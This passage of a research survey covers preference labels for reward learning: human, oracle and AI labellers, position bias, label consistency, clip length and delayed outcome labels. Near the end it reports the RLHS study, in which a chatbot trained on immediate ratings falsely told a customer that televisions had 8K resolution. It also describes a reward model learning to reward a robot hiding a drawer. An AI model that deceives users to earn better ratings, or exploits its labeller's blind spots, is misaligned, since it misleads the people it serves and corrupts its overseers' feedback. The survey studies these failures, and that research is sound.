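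Almost all of this gap comes from the two walking datasets. On one, the score fell from 108.1 with oracle labels to 90.8 with human labels, below the 100.7 that agents reached with no reward. On the other, it fell from 66.3 to 59.4. On the remaining five datasets, human labels did slightly better on average. With so few labels per dataset, two or three unusual answers could account for the difference.

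The labellers' expertise does not explain which datasets did worse. Kim and colleagues, who were specialists, provided the labels for walking, while four people without a robotics background labelled the robot-arm clips. The non-specialists' labels changed the success rate by less than two percentage points on each arm task.

Luu and colleagues left one hopping dataset out of this comparison because oracle labels did not work there with any method they tried, even in large numbers. They used human labels from Kim and colleagues instead, and VOTP scored 91. In the 2023 experiments, the standard reward model had shown the opposite pattern on the same dataset, scoring 63 with oracle labels and 12 with human labels. Both teams used the same recordings and trained the policy with IQL, so other details of training can determine whether human or oracle labels appear better.

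## AI models as labellers

An AI model can label pairs without human work, though it isn't always faster than a person. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini compare 10,000 pairs of robot clips in about ten hours, which is close to a person's pace of four seconds per pair. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an open model, InternVL3-78B, that took about 30 seconds per pair. Unlike contractors, a model can answer at any hour and in every training run. Anthropic used AI labels to train chatbots in 2022, and researchers soon applied the idea to games and robots.

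### From prompt to label

The program sends the model a prompt containing the goal in words, the two candidates and the allowed answers, such as "first", "second" or "no difference". For a chatbot, the candidates are two replies. For a robot, they are images or lists of numbers, such as the gripper's position at each step.

The simplest way to get a label from a language model is to read its written answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible token a probability. A program with access to these probabilities can use them instead of the written answer. If "first" has a probability of 0.6 and "second" has 0.2, the first candidate gets 0.6 / 0.8 = 75% of the label and the second gets 25%. These shares replace the 1 and 0 in the cross-entropy loss, so a comparison with nearly equal shares has less effect on the reward model than one with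 a clear preference. But when a model gives an answer 75%, that answer may be right more or less than 75% of the time.

Many models favour whichever candidate comes first, or whichever comes second. To correct for this, the program can ask about each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and average the results. Averaging the probabilities makes preferences look slightly weaker than they are. The labeller who chose clip A 88% of the time when it was on the left and 50% when it was on the right averaged 69%, but would have chosen it 73% of the time without the effect of position. Averaging the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), avoids this if position adds a constant amount to them. When only written answers are available, the program can keep the label if both orders give the same answer, and otherwise record a tie or drop the pair.

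The labels also depend on the prompt. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that asking for a written comparison before the label, rather than for the label straight away, led to better policies on three of four tasks. But when Wu and colleagues started from the same prompt, the model tended to choose the second image and mixed up details of the two. They got better labels by having the model describe each candidate separately before comparing them, and by encouraging it to abstain when the difference was unclear.

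### PRIMT, step by step

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the behaviour of simulated robots. Their program handles each pair of clips as follows:

1. It picks key frames from each clip: the first, the last, and moments when the robot pauses, moves abruptly or starts a new phase of the task.
2. It also writes out each clip as lists of numbers.
3. It sends GPT-4o the images in one query and the numbers in another. In each case, GPT-4o analyses both clips, chooses one or neither, checks the decision and gives a confidence from 0 to 1.
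4. It repeats both queries several times with the clips in shuffled order, and takes the most common answer from the images and the most common answer from the numbers.
5. It calculates a confidence score for each of these two answers. The score is usually the average of two things: the mean confidence that GPT-4o gave when choosing that answer, and the share of queries that produced it.
6. It combines the two answers. If they agree and at least one has high confidence, it keeps them. If they conflict, it leans towards the images when the clips look different, and towards the numbers when one clip's movement is much jerkier than the other's. If both have low confidence, it records no preference.

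For example, if the model chooses clip A in four of five image queries with a mean confidence of 0.9, the score for A is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85.

The program uses both images and numbers because they lead to different mistakes. In one pair of attempts to open a door, the images showed that one gripper had touched the hinge side instead of the handle. GPT-4o missed this when it had only the numbers. In another pair, both attempts failed and looked alike, but the numbers showed that one gripper had moved more steadily towards the handle.

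### Agreement with people

The largest recent comparison of AI and human labels uses text. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons of chatbot replies with expert human labels. The models agreed with the human labels on 79–85% of the pairs that people had not called ties. They also used JudgeBench, which has 350 items with objectively correct answers. The table shows six of the models. Position bias is the difference between one half and the share of comparisons won by the option in the first position, so 0.192 means that the first option won about 69% or 31% of the time.

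| Model | Agreement on MT-Bench | Kappa on MT-Bench | Correct on JudgeBench | Position bias on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.083 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.045 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 80.4% | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.192 |

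*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people agreed with each other on only 63% of MT-Bench comparisons. That figure counts ties as a separate answer, so it is not comparable with the percentages in the table. If people used the three answers about equally often, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. The 21 models' kappas range from 0.38 to 0.51, so AI labellers agree with people roughly as well as people agree with each other.

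Correction for chance probably explains only about half of the gap between the percentages and the kappas, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. On a balanced question with two answers, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, well above the 0.51 in the table. The rest of the gap is probably because the kappas include ties and the percentages don't.

Models that differ greatly as labellers can also get similar scores on MT-Bench. GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, are less than two points apart on it but 29 points apart on JudgeBench. When people disagree about which reply is better, even a much more capable labeller cannot agree with all of them.

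Dsouza and Kovatchev also tested small language models on the 720 pairs of chatbot replies that their students had labelled. They calculated how predictable each reply was to each model, and treated the more predictable reply in a pair as the model's choice. Agreement between the students, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.43 when the strength of preference counted. The models agreed with people less than that, but agreed with each other at 0.75 or more. Some of that agreement is expected because several comparisons were between two versions of the same model, but models from Mistral and Meta also agreed at this level. None of the models had more than about 8 billion parameters, so current models may behave differently. Still, high agreement between AI labellers does not show that they agree with people.

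### Accuracy on robot and game images

In simulations, researchers can check AI labels against the task's actual progress. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 100 pairs of images for each of ten tasks, from opening a drawer to milking a cow in Minecraft. A tenth model, built for Minecraft, labelled only the four Minecraft tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best overall, with 70–91% of its labels correct.

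Some of the other models seem to have ignored the images. Gemma 3 12B got exactly 50 of 100 pairs right on seven tasks. Random guessing gives exactly 50 correct answers only 8% of the time, so seven such scores are very unlikely to be luck. The first image was better in half of the pairs, so a model that gave the same answer every time would score exactly 50. CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a description, was instead wrong in 93 of 100 pairs on the drawer task, so it must have been reliably responding to the wrong feature.

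Wu and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the similarity of the images. They took pairs of frames from a recording of each task and varied how far apart the frames were. The table shows accuracy averaged over five open models and up to four tasks.

| Frames apart | Model abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
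| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

The models answered few questions about nearly identical frames, and were often wrong when they did. Like people, they were much more accurate when the difference was large. They may be less accurate in real training, because frames from one good recording show steady progress, while a learning agent often fails in ways that are hard to rank. Luu, Lee and colleagues showed Gemini three frames from each clip in a dataset where about half the attempts had failed. Between 69% and 81% of its labels were correct, depending on the task.

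### Reversing the order and repeating the question

Feng and colleagues tested 13 models on 650 questions. Each question had six replies, which made 15 pairs, and the models judged every pair in both orders. When a single model had written all six replies, so that they were similar in quality, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases, including changes between a preference and a tie. People were inconsistent on 33% of pairs in the complex tasks, so the best models may be more consistent than people on this kind of question.

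Norman and colleagues found that reversing the order of the responses changed 3.5–19% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 2–38% on JudgeBench, depending on the model. As *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out, when a model's verdict changes with the order, one of its two verdicts must be right and the other wrong, so a model that changes its verdict on 38% of pairs can be right at most 81% of the time, averaged over both orders. A model can change many verdicts and still have low position bias, because changes towards the first position can balance changes towards the second.

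Repeating the question usually changes fewer answers. Norman and colleagues ran each test three to five times at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable token. Krippendorff's alpha between runs on MT-Bench was 0.93–0.99. But stability depends on the set-up. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 2.0% to 21.2% of outcomes changed between identical runs.

Overall results can be stable even when individual labels are not. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had two AI labellers compare the same two chatbots ten times at temperature 0. Some labels changed, but the same chatbot won overall every time. Reward models also learn from many labels, so random changes may do less damage than their frequency suggests.

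Order effects also make it harder to test whether preferences are transitive. A model that always chooses the first item will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A if the questions list the items in that order. The order alone produces this cycle. Feng and colleagues counted how many of the 30 answers to each question would have to change before all of them fitted one ranking, with ties allowed. For people on complex tasks, the average was 6.5. On average, 33% of the 15 pairs, or 5.0 pairs, had conflicting answers in their two orders, and each of these pairs needs at least one change. That leaves an average of at most 1.5 changes per question to resolve conflicts between pairs, such as cycles.

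Feng and colleagues suggest that the models are inconsistent partly because they use different criteria for different pairs of replies to the same question. Having the models write their own criteria first reduced order inconsistency by 16% and the number of changes needed for a ranking by 11%.

### Why stable labels can still be wrong

Researchers can make AI labels more stable by asking the model each question several times and taking a majority vote. Whether this makes the labels more accurate depends on what caused the mistakes.

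Suppose an AI labeller compares 100 pairs of clips of a robot opening a drawer. In 80 pairs the drawer is visible, and the labeller picks the better clip 90% of the time. In the other 20, the gripper hides the drawer in the worse clip. The labeller mistakes the hidden drawer for an open one and picks the worse clip 90% of the time. Overall, it picks the better clip 74% of the time.

Suppose a group of people are also right 74% of the time, but they make their mistakes independently and are equally likely to be wrong on any pair. The table compares repeated answers from the model with single answers from different people. "Same label again" is how often a second round of voting would give the same result.

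| Votes per pair | AI: correct | AI: same label again | People: correct | People: same label again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 82% | 74% | 62% |
| 5 | 79% | 98% | 89% | 80% |
| 25 | 80% | Nearly 100% | Over 99% | 99% |

With 25 votes, the AI labels hardly ever change, but a fifth of them are wrong. More votes would not correct the errors, and neither would swapping the clips, because the drawer stays hidden in either order. A confidence score based on how often the model repeats an answer, as in PRIMT, would be as high on the 20 misjudged pairs as on the rest.

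People's scattered mistakes mostly make the learned differences in reward smaller. The AI labeller's mistakes all favour clips in which the drawer is hidden, so the reward model can learn to reward hiding it. The policy may then hide the drawer more often, which produces more pairs that the labeller misjudges.

Human labellers can share mistakes, and AI models can make random ones. But a bias in one of 40 contractors affects about a fortieth of the labels, while a bias in a model that does all the labelling can affect every label. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that panels of models improved consistency by up to 15%, but consistent labels can still be wrong. For example, among the 21 models Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest position bias, yet both had an alpha of at least 0.95 across repeated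 runs.

### Policies trained on AI labels

In one of the clearest comparisons of AI and oracle labels, Luu, Lee and colleagues trained policies on recordings of a simulated robot arm, using the same basic algorithm with labels from either Gemini or an oracle. They also trained policies to imitate the recordings without any labels. The last three columns show success rates.

| Task | Gemini labels correct | Gemini labels | Oracle labels | No labels |
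|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 61.5% |
| Sweep a block into a hole | 69% | 65.5% | 84.0% | 49.3% |
| Slide a plate | 81% | 58.7% | 57.0% | 39.1% |
| Open a door | 70% | 70.9% | 85.0% | 57.5% |
| Average | 73% | 70.0% | 78.3% | 51.9% |

On average, AI labels produced 69% of the improvement that oracle labels did. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose one training setting for the AI-labelled policies separately for each task, based on the final results. The share of correct labels doesn't explain the differences between tasks. About 70% of labels were correct for both the drawer and the door, but AI labels did almost as well as oracle labels on the drawer and much worse on the door, probably because the kinds of mistake differed.

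AI labels have sometimes done better than oracle labels. Wang, Sun and colleagues trained policies from scratch on seven tasks, changing only the source of the reward. AI labels did about as well as oracle labels on five tasks, worse on folding a cloth, and better on sweeping a block into a hole. The researchers suspect the programmed reward for sweeping was at fault, because it gave the robot extra reward for grasping the block, which the task didn't require. But oracle labels did much better on the same task in Luu, Lee and colleagues' experiment, so AI labels have no general advantage on sweeping.

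PRIMT also outperformed policies trained on oracle labels at sweeping and inserting a peg, and came close on the other six tasks. These results don't show that its labels were better, because PRIMT also used a language model to generate examples of useful behaviour before training and altered versions of good clips during training. The policies trained on oracle labels had neither. Removing the altered clips made PRIMT's final performance much worse.

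Wu and colleagues compared Wang, Sun and colleagues' method, using AI labels, with PEBBLE, using oracle labels, on six robot-arm tasks. The AI-labelled method succeeded 65% of the time on average, and PEBBLE 51%. AI labels did better on four tasks, including opening a window (69% against 5%), and oracle labels did better on pressing a button and pushing a ball into a goal. This experiment has a similar problem, because the AI-labelled method chose pairs at random and PEBBLE chose pairs whose predicted labels were uncertain, so the labels may not explain the difference.

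Chen and colleagues compared AI labels with direct training on the true reward, and found that the reward model can matter as much as the labeller. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to provide labels for two methods on four Minecraft tasks. The older method scores each image separately, and the new one also learns to judge whether the agent has made progress since an earlier image.

| Minecraft task | AI labels, older method | AI labels, new method | True reward |
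|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 29% | 52% | 58% |

These success rates are probably too high because they come from the best point in each training run, and the small differences may be due to chance because there were only three runs. The low score for milking with the true reward suggests that this reward was hard to learn from.

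All these policy experiments compare AI labels with programmed rewards, so they don't show whether people would have given better labels. The labellers are also well behind today's best models, and a better labeller can improve results. PRIMT's performance fell by 16–26% when Wang, Zhao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

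## How much of the behaviour the labeller sees

Most labellers in these experiments, human or AI, judged a second or two of movement, a few still images or a single chatbot reply. Researchers call such labels short-horizon or myopic, but these words can refer to three problems. The clip may be short, the labeller may give most weight to its end, or the labeller may have to judge before the consequences appear.

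Each problem can occur without the others. A two-second clip of Pong can show both a shot and the point it wins, while a one-minute clip of a robot carrying a tray can stop just before the robot drops it. A labeller who mostly remembers the ending can misjudge a clip of any length. Longer clips show more consequences but give the labeller more to forget. Christiano and colleagues tried to stop labellers from giving the ending too much weight. Their instructions for comparing robot arms reaching for a target told labellers to prefer an arm that stayed at a middling distance throughout to one that was near for a while and far for a while.

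### Why clips last one to two seconds

Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips for robots (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7-second clips for Atari (25 steps). They chose these lengths partly based on how long people took to answer. People needed a while just to understand the scene in very short clips, but for longer clips the time per comparison grew roughly linearly with clip length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in this linear range.

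Even shorter clips would save little time, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person needs three seconds to take in a new pair, plus the time to watch it. In an hour, that person can compare about 1,160 pairs of 0.1-second clips or 800 pairs of 1.5-second clips. The longer clips yield 31% fewer labels, but each label covers 15 times as much behaviour.

Labels that cover more behaviour can teach the reward model more. When the researchers cut the segments in their robot tasks to a single step, the policies did much worse with the same 700 labels. Matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. The policies did worse because each label carried information about two moments instead of 30 to 120. Confusion cannot explain the difference, because an oracle generated the labels directly from the reward. The researchers did not repeat this test on Atari games,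 where their reward model needs several consecutive frames as input.

Overall, they found longer clips significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame, though they give no figures. A label is one answer however long the clip is, so it cannot show which of 60 frames determined the labeller's choice.

People may also need longer clips for context. The researchers found that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare than single frames. They suggested that short clips might explain the failure on Qbert, but did not report testing the game with longer ones. Ibarz and colleagues later trained a reward model on human labels for short Qbert clips, and it still followed the score over 1,000 steps.

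The Atari instructions limited what labellers could consider even further. Contractors had to ignore how the agent got into its situation, including how many lives it had left and which level it had reached. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they had to treat the clip as average play. These rules suit a reward model that adds up the reward inside each clip, but they require labellers to disregard consequences they can easily foresee.

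*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem by comparing two clips of a fast car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car scrapes the wall but escapes. The first clip has the higher total reward because it leaves out the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

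### Computed labels for segments of 1 to 20 steps

Knox and colleagues also tested how segment length affects learning. They used 30 small grid worlds (100 according to their plot captions), in which an agent gains or loses points as it moves from cell to cell towards a goal. They created segments of 1 to 20 steps by randomly choosing a starting cell and a series of actions.

The researchers labelled the segments with two formulas. One compared partial returns, and the other compared regret, which also counts how the actions affect the reward the agent can get after the segment ends. With each formula, they made one set of labels without errors and another with random errors. They then learned a reward function from each set, using the formula that had produced its labels, and counted the tasks in which the resulting policy was close to optimal. They did this with seven dataset sizes, from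 3 to 3,000 comparisons.

The table shows the rank correlation between segment length and success, averaged over the seven amounts of data. A correlation of 1 would mean that success rose with every increase in length, and 0 would mean no relation. The researchers calculated it from lengths of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 steps.

| Labels based on | Random errors | Average correlation | p-value | Size of the effect, as the researchers judged it |
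|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | No | 0.80 | 0.016 | Large |
| Partial return | Yes | 0.51 | 0.016 | Smaller but visible |
| Regret | No | 0.25 | 0.219 | None |
| Regret | Yes | 0.47 | 0.016 | Minor |

With seven amounts of data, the lowest p-value this test can produce is 0.016. This value means that the correlation was positive for every amount of data, but it does not measure the size of the benefit from longer segments.

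Longer segments probably help partial-return labels because they combine several events. If each segment has only one step, an error-free label can show that reaching the goal is better than collecting a coin, but not how much better. Comparing a longer segment that contains two coins and a roadblock with a stretch of empty road can show whether the two coins outweigh the roadblock. Random errors provide some of this information even for single steps, because a labeller makes fewer mistakes when the difference between the segments is large. This may be why length mattered less when the labels contained errors.

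Regret labels depend less on segment length because they reflect what each step leads to. With 20-step segments and no errors, the two formulas performed about equally well, because more of the consequences happened within the segment and partial return could include them.

This experiment measures how useful the labels are per comparison, not per minute of a labeller's time. Three thousand comparisons contain 6,000 steps when each segment has one step and 120,000 when each has 20. The results therefore support the finding that longer clips are more helpful per clip, but they don't show which length is best when labelling time is limited.

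### Dividing a fixed viewing budget

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) present an algorithm of the same name that trains a policy on comparisons of segments without first fitting a reward model. They assume that a labeller adds up the reward inside a segment and then guesses how much reward the agent will get afterwards if it keeps behaving the same way.

Suppose the labeller can watch N steps in total before each policy update. A pair of segments of length L uses 2L steps, so the labeller can compare N/(2L) pairs. Doubling the segment length halves the number of pairs.

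The shorter the segment, the more its score depends on the labeller's guess about the future. If that guess is wrong by at most ν and the discount factor is γ, it adds an error of at most γ^(L−1) ν to the score of a segment of length L. This bound shrinks as L grows, because the guess then concerns a later future, which is discounted more.

The researchers combine the two effects in a limit on the error when estimating how good a policy is. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

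1/(1 − γ) · √(L ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) ν.

The first part is the sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, gives a bound on it. If every reward is between 0 and 1, a segment's score lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The bound is proportional to this range and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. There are N/(2L) samples, so the bound grows with the square root of L.

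The table applies the formula to an invented labeller whose guesses may be wrong by up to 20. It assumes a budget of 90,000 steps, a δ of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, which means scores range from 0 to 100.

| Segment length | Pairs | Sampling error | Error from guessing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 | 0.6 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| 50 | 900 | 4.5 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
| 200 | 225 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 11.8 |
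| 1,000 | 45 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 20.2 |

Of these lengths, 200 steps gives the lowest limit. But if the labeller's guesses were never wrong by more than 2, single steps would be best, with a total of 2.6 compared with 5.7 for 50 steps. The best length therefore depends on how well the labeller can predict the agent's future, and researchers rarely know how well that is.

The formula probably overstates the benefit of short segments for human labellers. It measures effort only by the number of steps they watch, so 45,000 comparisons of single steps count the same as 45 comparisons of 1,000 steps. But people also need time to understand each new pair. The formula also averages numerical scores, whereas a preference label only records which segment the labeller preferred.

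### What the SP3O experiments tested

Assmus and colleagues trained three simulated robots with SP3O, using segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps, and compared it with three algorithms that learn from comparisons of whole runs. When runs were longest, SP3O did better than all three on every robot with at least one segment length. Its average reward per step rose with run length on two of the robots and stayed constant on the third.

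In a separate test, the researchers tried segment lengths from 5 to 40 steps on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. They used six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged 4,000 training runs for each result. The best length rose with the budget. The formula predicts this, because a larger budget reduces sampling error and so allows longer segments.

The simulated labeller in these experiments didn't have to guess what would happen after a segment ended, because the program used the reward that the agent went on to earn in the same run. It added this to the reward inside the segment, so each segment's score was the return from its first step onwards, regardless of the segment's length. Changing the length altered the number of pairs and the number of actions that shared the credit for each answer, but not how much of the run the score covered. The experiments therefore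 don't show how length affects a person who has to predict what will happen next.

The program also used far more answers than people could provide. It used 50 per pair to estimate how strong each preference was. With five-step segments and runs of 1,000 steps, that comes to about 45 million answers for one policy. The researchers acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain.

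They also tested SP3O on making a language model's text less toxic, with sentences as segments. A program that scores toxicity supplied the labels. SP3O did better than one of the whole-text algorithms and about as well as the other. When the model wrote longer texts during training, SP3O reduced toxicity faster and the other algorithms reduced it more slowly. Sentences may work well here because a reader can usually recognize an insult without seeing the rest of the text. One sentence would not be enough to judge whether a piece of advice will turn out well.

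### Rating one reply or a whole conversation

Chatbot developers usually ask labellers to compare two candidates for the next reply. A reply that looks worse at first can lead to a better conversation, such as when a chatbot asks for a missing detail instead of answering at once. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, describes how researchers have extended preference training from single replies to whole conversations. Some projects collect both kinds of judgement. *InterMT* (2025), which covers conversations that include images, has one prompt for an AI judge to score a single turn from 0 to 3, and another for comparing two responses on the quality of the whole conversation.

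Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, compared the approaches in simulated lessons. One small language model played a teacher and another played a student, whose preferred way of learning the teacher did not know. Gemini Ultra, a larger model from Google, supplied the labels in three ways:

- It compared two possible remarks by the teacher and judged their likely effect on the lesson.
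- It compared the same kind of remarks after a program had continued the lesson from each one to the end.
- It compared two complete lessons that had developed separately from the beginning.

The researchers trained a teacher on each set of labels, then had another language model compare the teachers' lessons. The teacher trained on judgements of complete lessons won 60% of comparisons with the one trained on immediate judgements of remarks, and 59% with the one trained on judgements of remarks and their continuations.

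Seeing how the lesson continued did not improve the labeller's judgements of single remarks. The teacher trained on immediate judgements won 51.5% of the time against the one whose labeller had seen the continuations, and 51% with a different training algorithm. Lang and colleagues suggest that the continuations become outdated as the teacher's policy changes. Chance may also play a part, because the teacher can make a good remark and then spoil the lesson with a mistake.

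The advantage of comparing complete lessons was also uneven across model sizes. Gemini Ultra, used as the judge, chose the teacher trained on complete lessons over the one trained on immediate judgements 55% of the time for a model with 770 million parameters, and 82% for one with 3 billion. Labels may not explain all of this advantage, because the researchers paired the complete lessons with a training algorithm designed for long conversations. No people labelled the lessons, so the experiment doesn't show whether human labellers could compare complete lessons reliably.

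### Labels that wait for the next exchange

In a narrower task, labels given later in the conversation did help. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, trained chatbots to respond to ambiguous questions, such as one about "football", a word that can refer to different sports. They suspected that labellers who see only the next reply prefer a complete answer that guesses the user's meaning over a clarifying question.

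Their program generated six clarifying questions for each user request. A simulated user replied to each one, and the chatbot then gave an answer. The preferred label went to the clarifying question that led to the right answer for the most users. For comparison, the researchers ranked the same clarifying questions with a reward model that other developers had trained on 3.8 million judgements of single replies.

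The table shows F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 measures how well the chatbot's answers match the set of answers that different users wanted, and the maximum is 100.

| Chatbot | Before preference training | Labels based on one reply | Labels based on the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Labels based on the next answer led to scores 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than labels based on one reply. Some of this gain may come from the correct answers, which the later labels used but the existing reward model did not have. Looking ahead did not always help. Another method ranked clarifying questions by how probable the correct answers became after the user's reply, and with Llama 2 it scored 27.2, slightly below the labels based on one reply.

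Zhang, Knox and Choi looked only one exchange ahead. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to longer conversations with a particular goal. Its program generates several possible replies, continues the conversation from each one with a simulated user for a chosen number of steps, and then has an evaluator score the replies. The labels depend on how realistic the simulated user is. If it is more patient than real people, the labels may favour a chatbot that asks too many questions.

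### Rating advice before and after the outcome

A labeller who judges early has to predict the outcome, and a chatbot can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with a chatbot that helped customers choose among three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customers had to ask about them. The researchers scored each decision as follows:

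- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

A customer who paid $500 when a suitable product cost $400 would therefore score 0.8.

The researchers trained one chatbot on labels given immediately after the conversation and another on labels given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met their requirement. A language model played the customers and chose between pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training labels for each task. With immediate labels, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their decisions fell. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate labels falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed. The chatbot trained on later labels correctly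 said that none of the televisions did.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people. Each person talked to one chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and they could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate labels | Chatbot trained on later labels |
|---|---|---|
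| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Return rate | 64% | 23% |

Users first rated the two chatbots about the same, although one led to much worse decisions. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random user of the better chatbot would have given a higher rating than a random user of the worse one about 49% of the time before learning the outcome, and about 71% of the time afterwards. Collecting more of the first ratings would not have corrected the mistake, because users shared it.

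The study's participants evaluated the finished chatbots but did not provide the training labels. The study is therefore good evidence that people's early ratings can be misleading, but weaker evidence about how well a chatbot would learn from later ratings.

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation of the outcome can improve labels. If the simulation does not use the chatbot's claims, the chatbot cannot make the simulated product better by lying about it. Lying can still distort the labeller's own prediction, which depends partly on those claims.

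This experiment's outcome was unusually easy to simulate, because the program only had to check one feature in a table. The researchers acknowledge that advice with many later consequences would need more elaborate simulations. Even in the shop, the second rating could miss some mistakes, because people who bought nothing received no further information and so could not mark down a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

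## When short comparisons contradict one another

Leaving out consequences does not by itself make labels from short clips contradict one another. Suppose a labeller adds up the true reward at every step of a clip and always prefers the clip with the higher total. The true reward function then explains all of the labeller's answers, however long the clips are. The labeller might prefer a clip of a car speeding towards a wall to a clip of a slow car, but prefer the slow car when the speeding car's clip is long enough to include the crash. Both answers fit a reward function that gives points for speed and takes away many more for a crash. A policy trained on that reward will avoid the wall, because training maximizes reward over the whole run.

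Labels contradict one another when no way of assigning rewards to individual steps can reproduce them all. Random mistakes can cause this, but so can careful labellers who judge by something other than total reward.

### Extra weight on the end of a clip

Suppose a labeller judges two-step clips as the myopic teacher does, giving the first step 90% of the weight of the second. Event a is worth 1.05 points, event b is worth 1 point, and n means nothing happens.

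| Clips compared | Weighted scores | Preferred clip | What the answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (n, b) and (a, n) | 1.00 and 0.945 | (n, b) | b is worth more than a |
| (n, a) and (b, n) | 1.05 and 0.90 | (n, a) | a is worth more than b |

No reward function that simply adds up the rewards for each step can fit both answers, but the usual tests of self-consistency would miss the problem. The labeller has followed one rule without error and would give the same answers next week. Their preferences would also never form a cycle, because the rule gives each clip a single weighted score.

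The harm depends on when events happen within a clip. If each event is equally likely to come first or last, a wins three of the four comparisons, and the reward model correctly ranks it above b. Clips cut at random points in a run may balance out in this way, which could be one reason the myopic teacher had no consistent effect on simulated robots. If a usually comes early and b late, the model can learn to rank b above a. That could happen if every clip begins at a fixed point, such as the start of an attempt.

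Longer clips make such conflicts possible in more cases. In the example, the two answers conflict only because b is worth more than 90% of a. If ten steps separated the events, b would only have to be worth more than 35% of a. One-step clips cannot produce this kind of conflict.

Labellers who give extra weight to the beginning cause the same problem in reverse. A program could avoid it by fitting the reward model with the labeller's own weights, but this requires knowing those weights. Knox and colleagues point out that people do not usually discount the future at a constant rate, so a single discount factor may not be enough.

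### Partial return and regret

Labellers may also consider what could happen after a clip ends. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge how good the agent's decisions were, and compared partial return with regret:

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

Here V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given situation. Regret is therefore the reward the agent can no longer collect because of its choices. It is zero if every action was the best available. This version applies when actions have predictable results. When chance is involved, the general version uses each action's average result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

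The table covers two pairs of clips. In the first, the agent starts five steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step. The second is the earlier example of the car and the wall, with a penalty of 1 point for a scrape and 50 for a crash. The five-step distance and the car's penalties are invented.

| Clip | V(start) | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
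| Two steps away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |
| Car heads for the wall, crash now unavoidable | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Car scrapes the wall and escapes | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first pair, partial return gives no reason to prefer either clip. If regret replaces partial return in the Bradley-Terry model, the labeller has a 98% chance of choosing the clip that moves towards the goal. In the second pair, regret strongly favours the car that escapes.

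### Regret labels are consistent but do not measure reward

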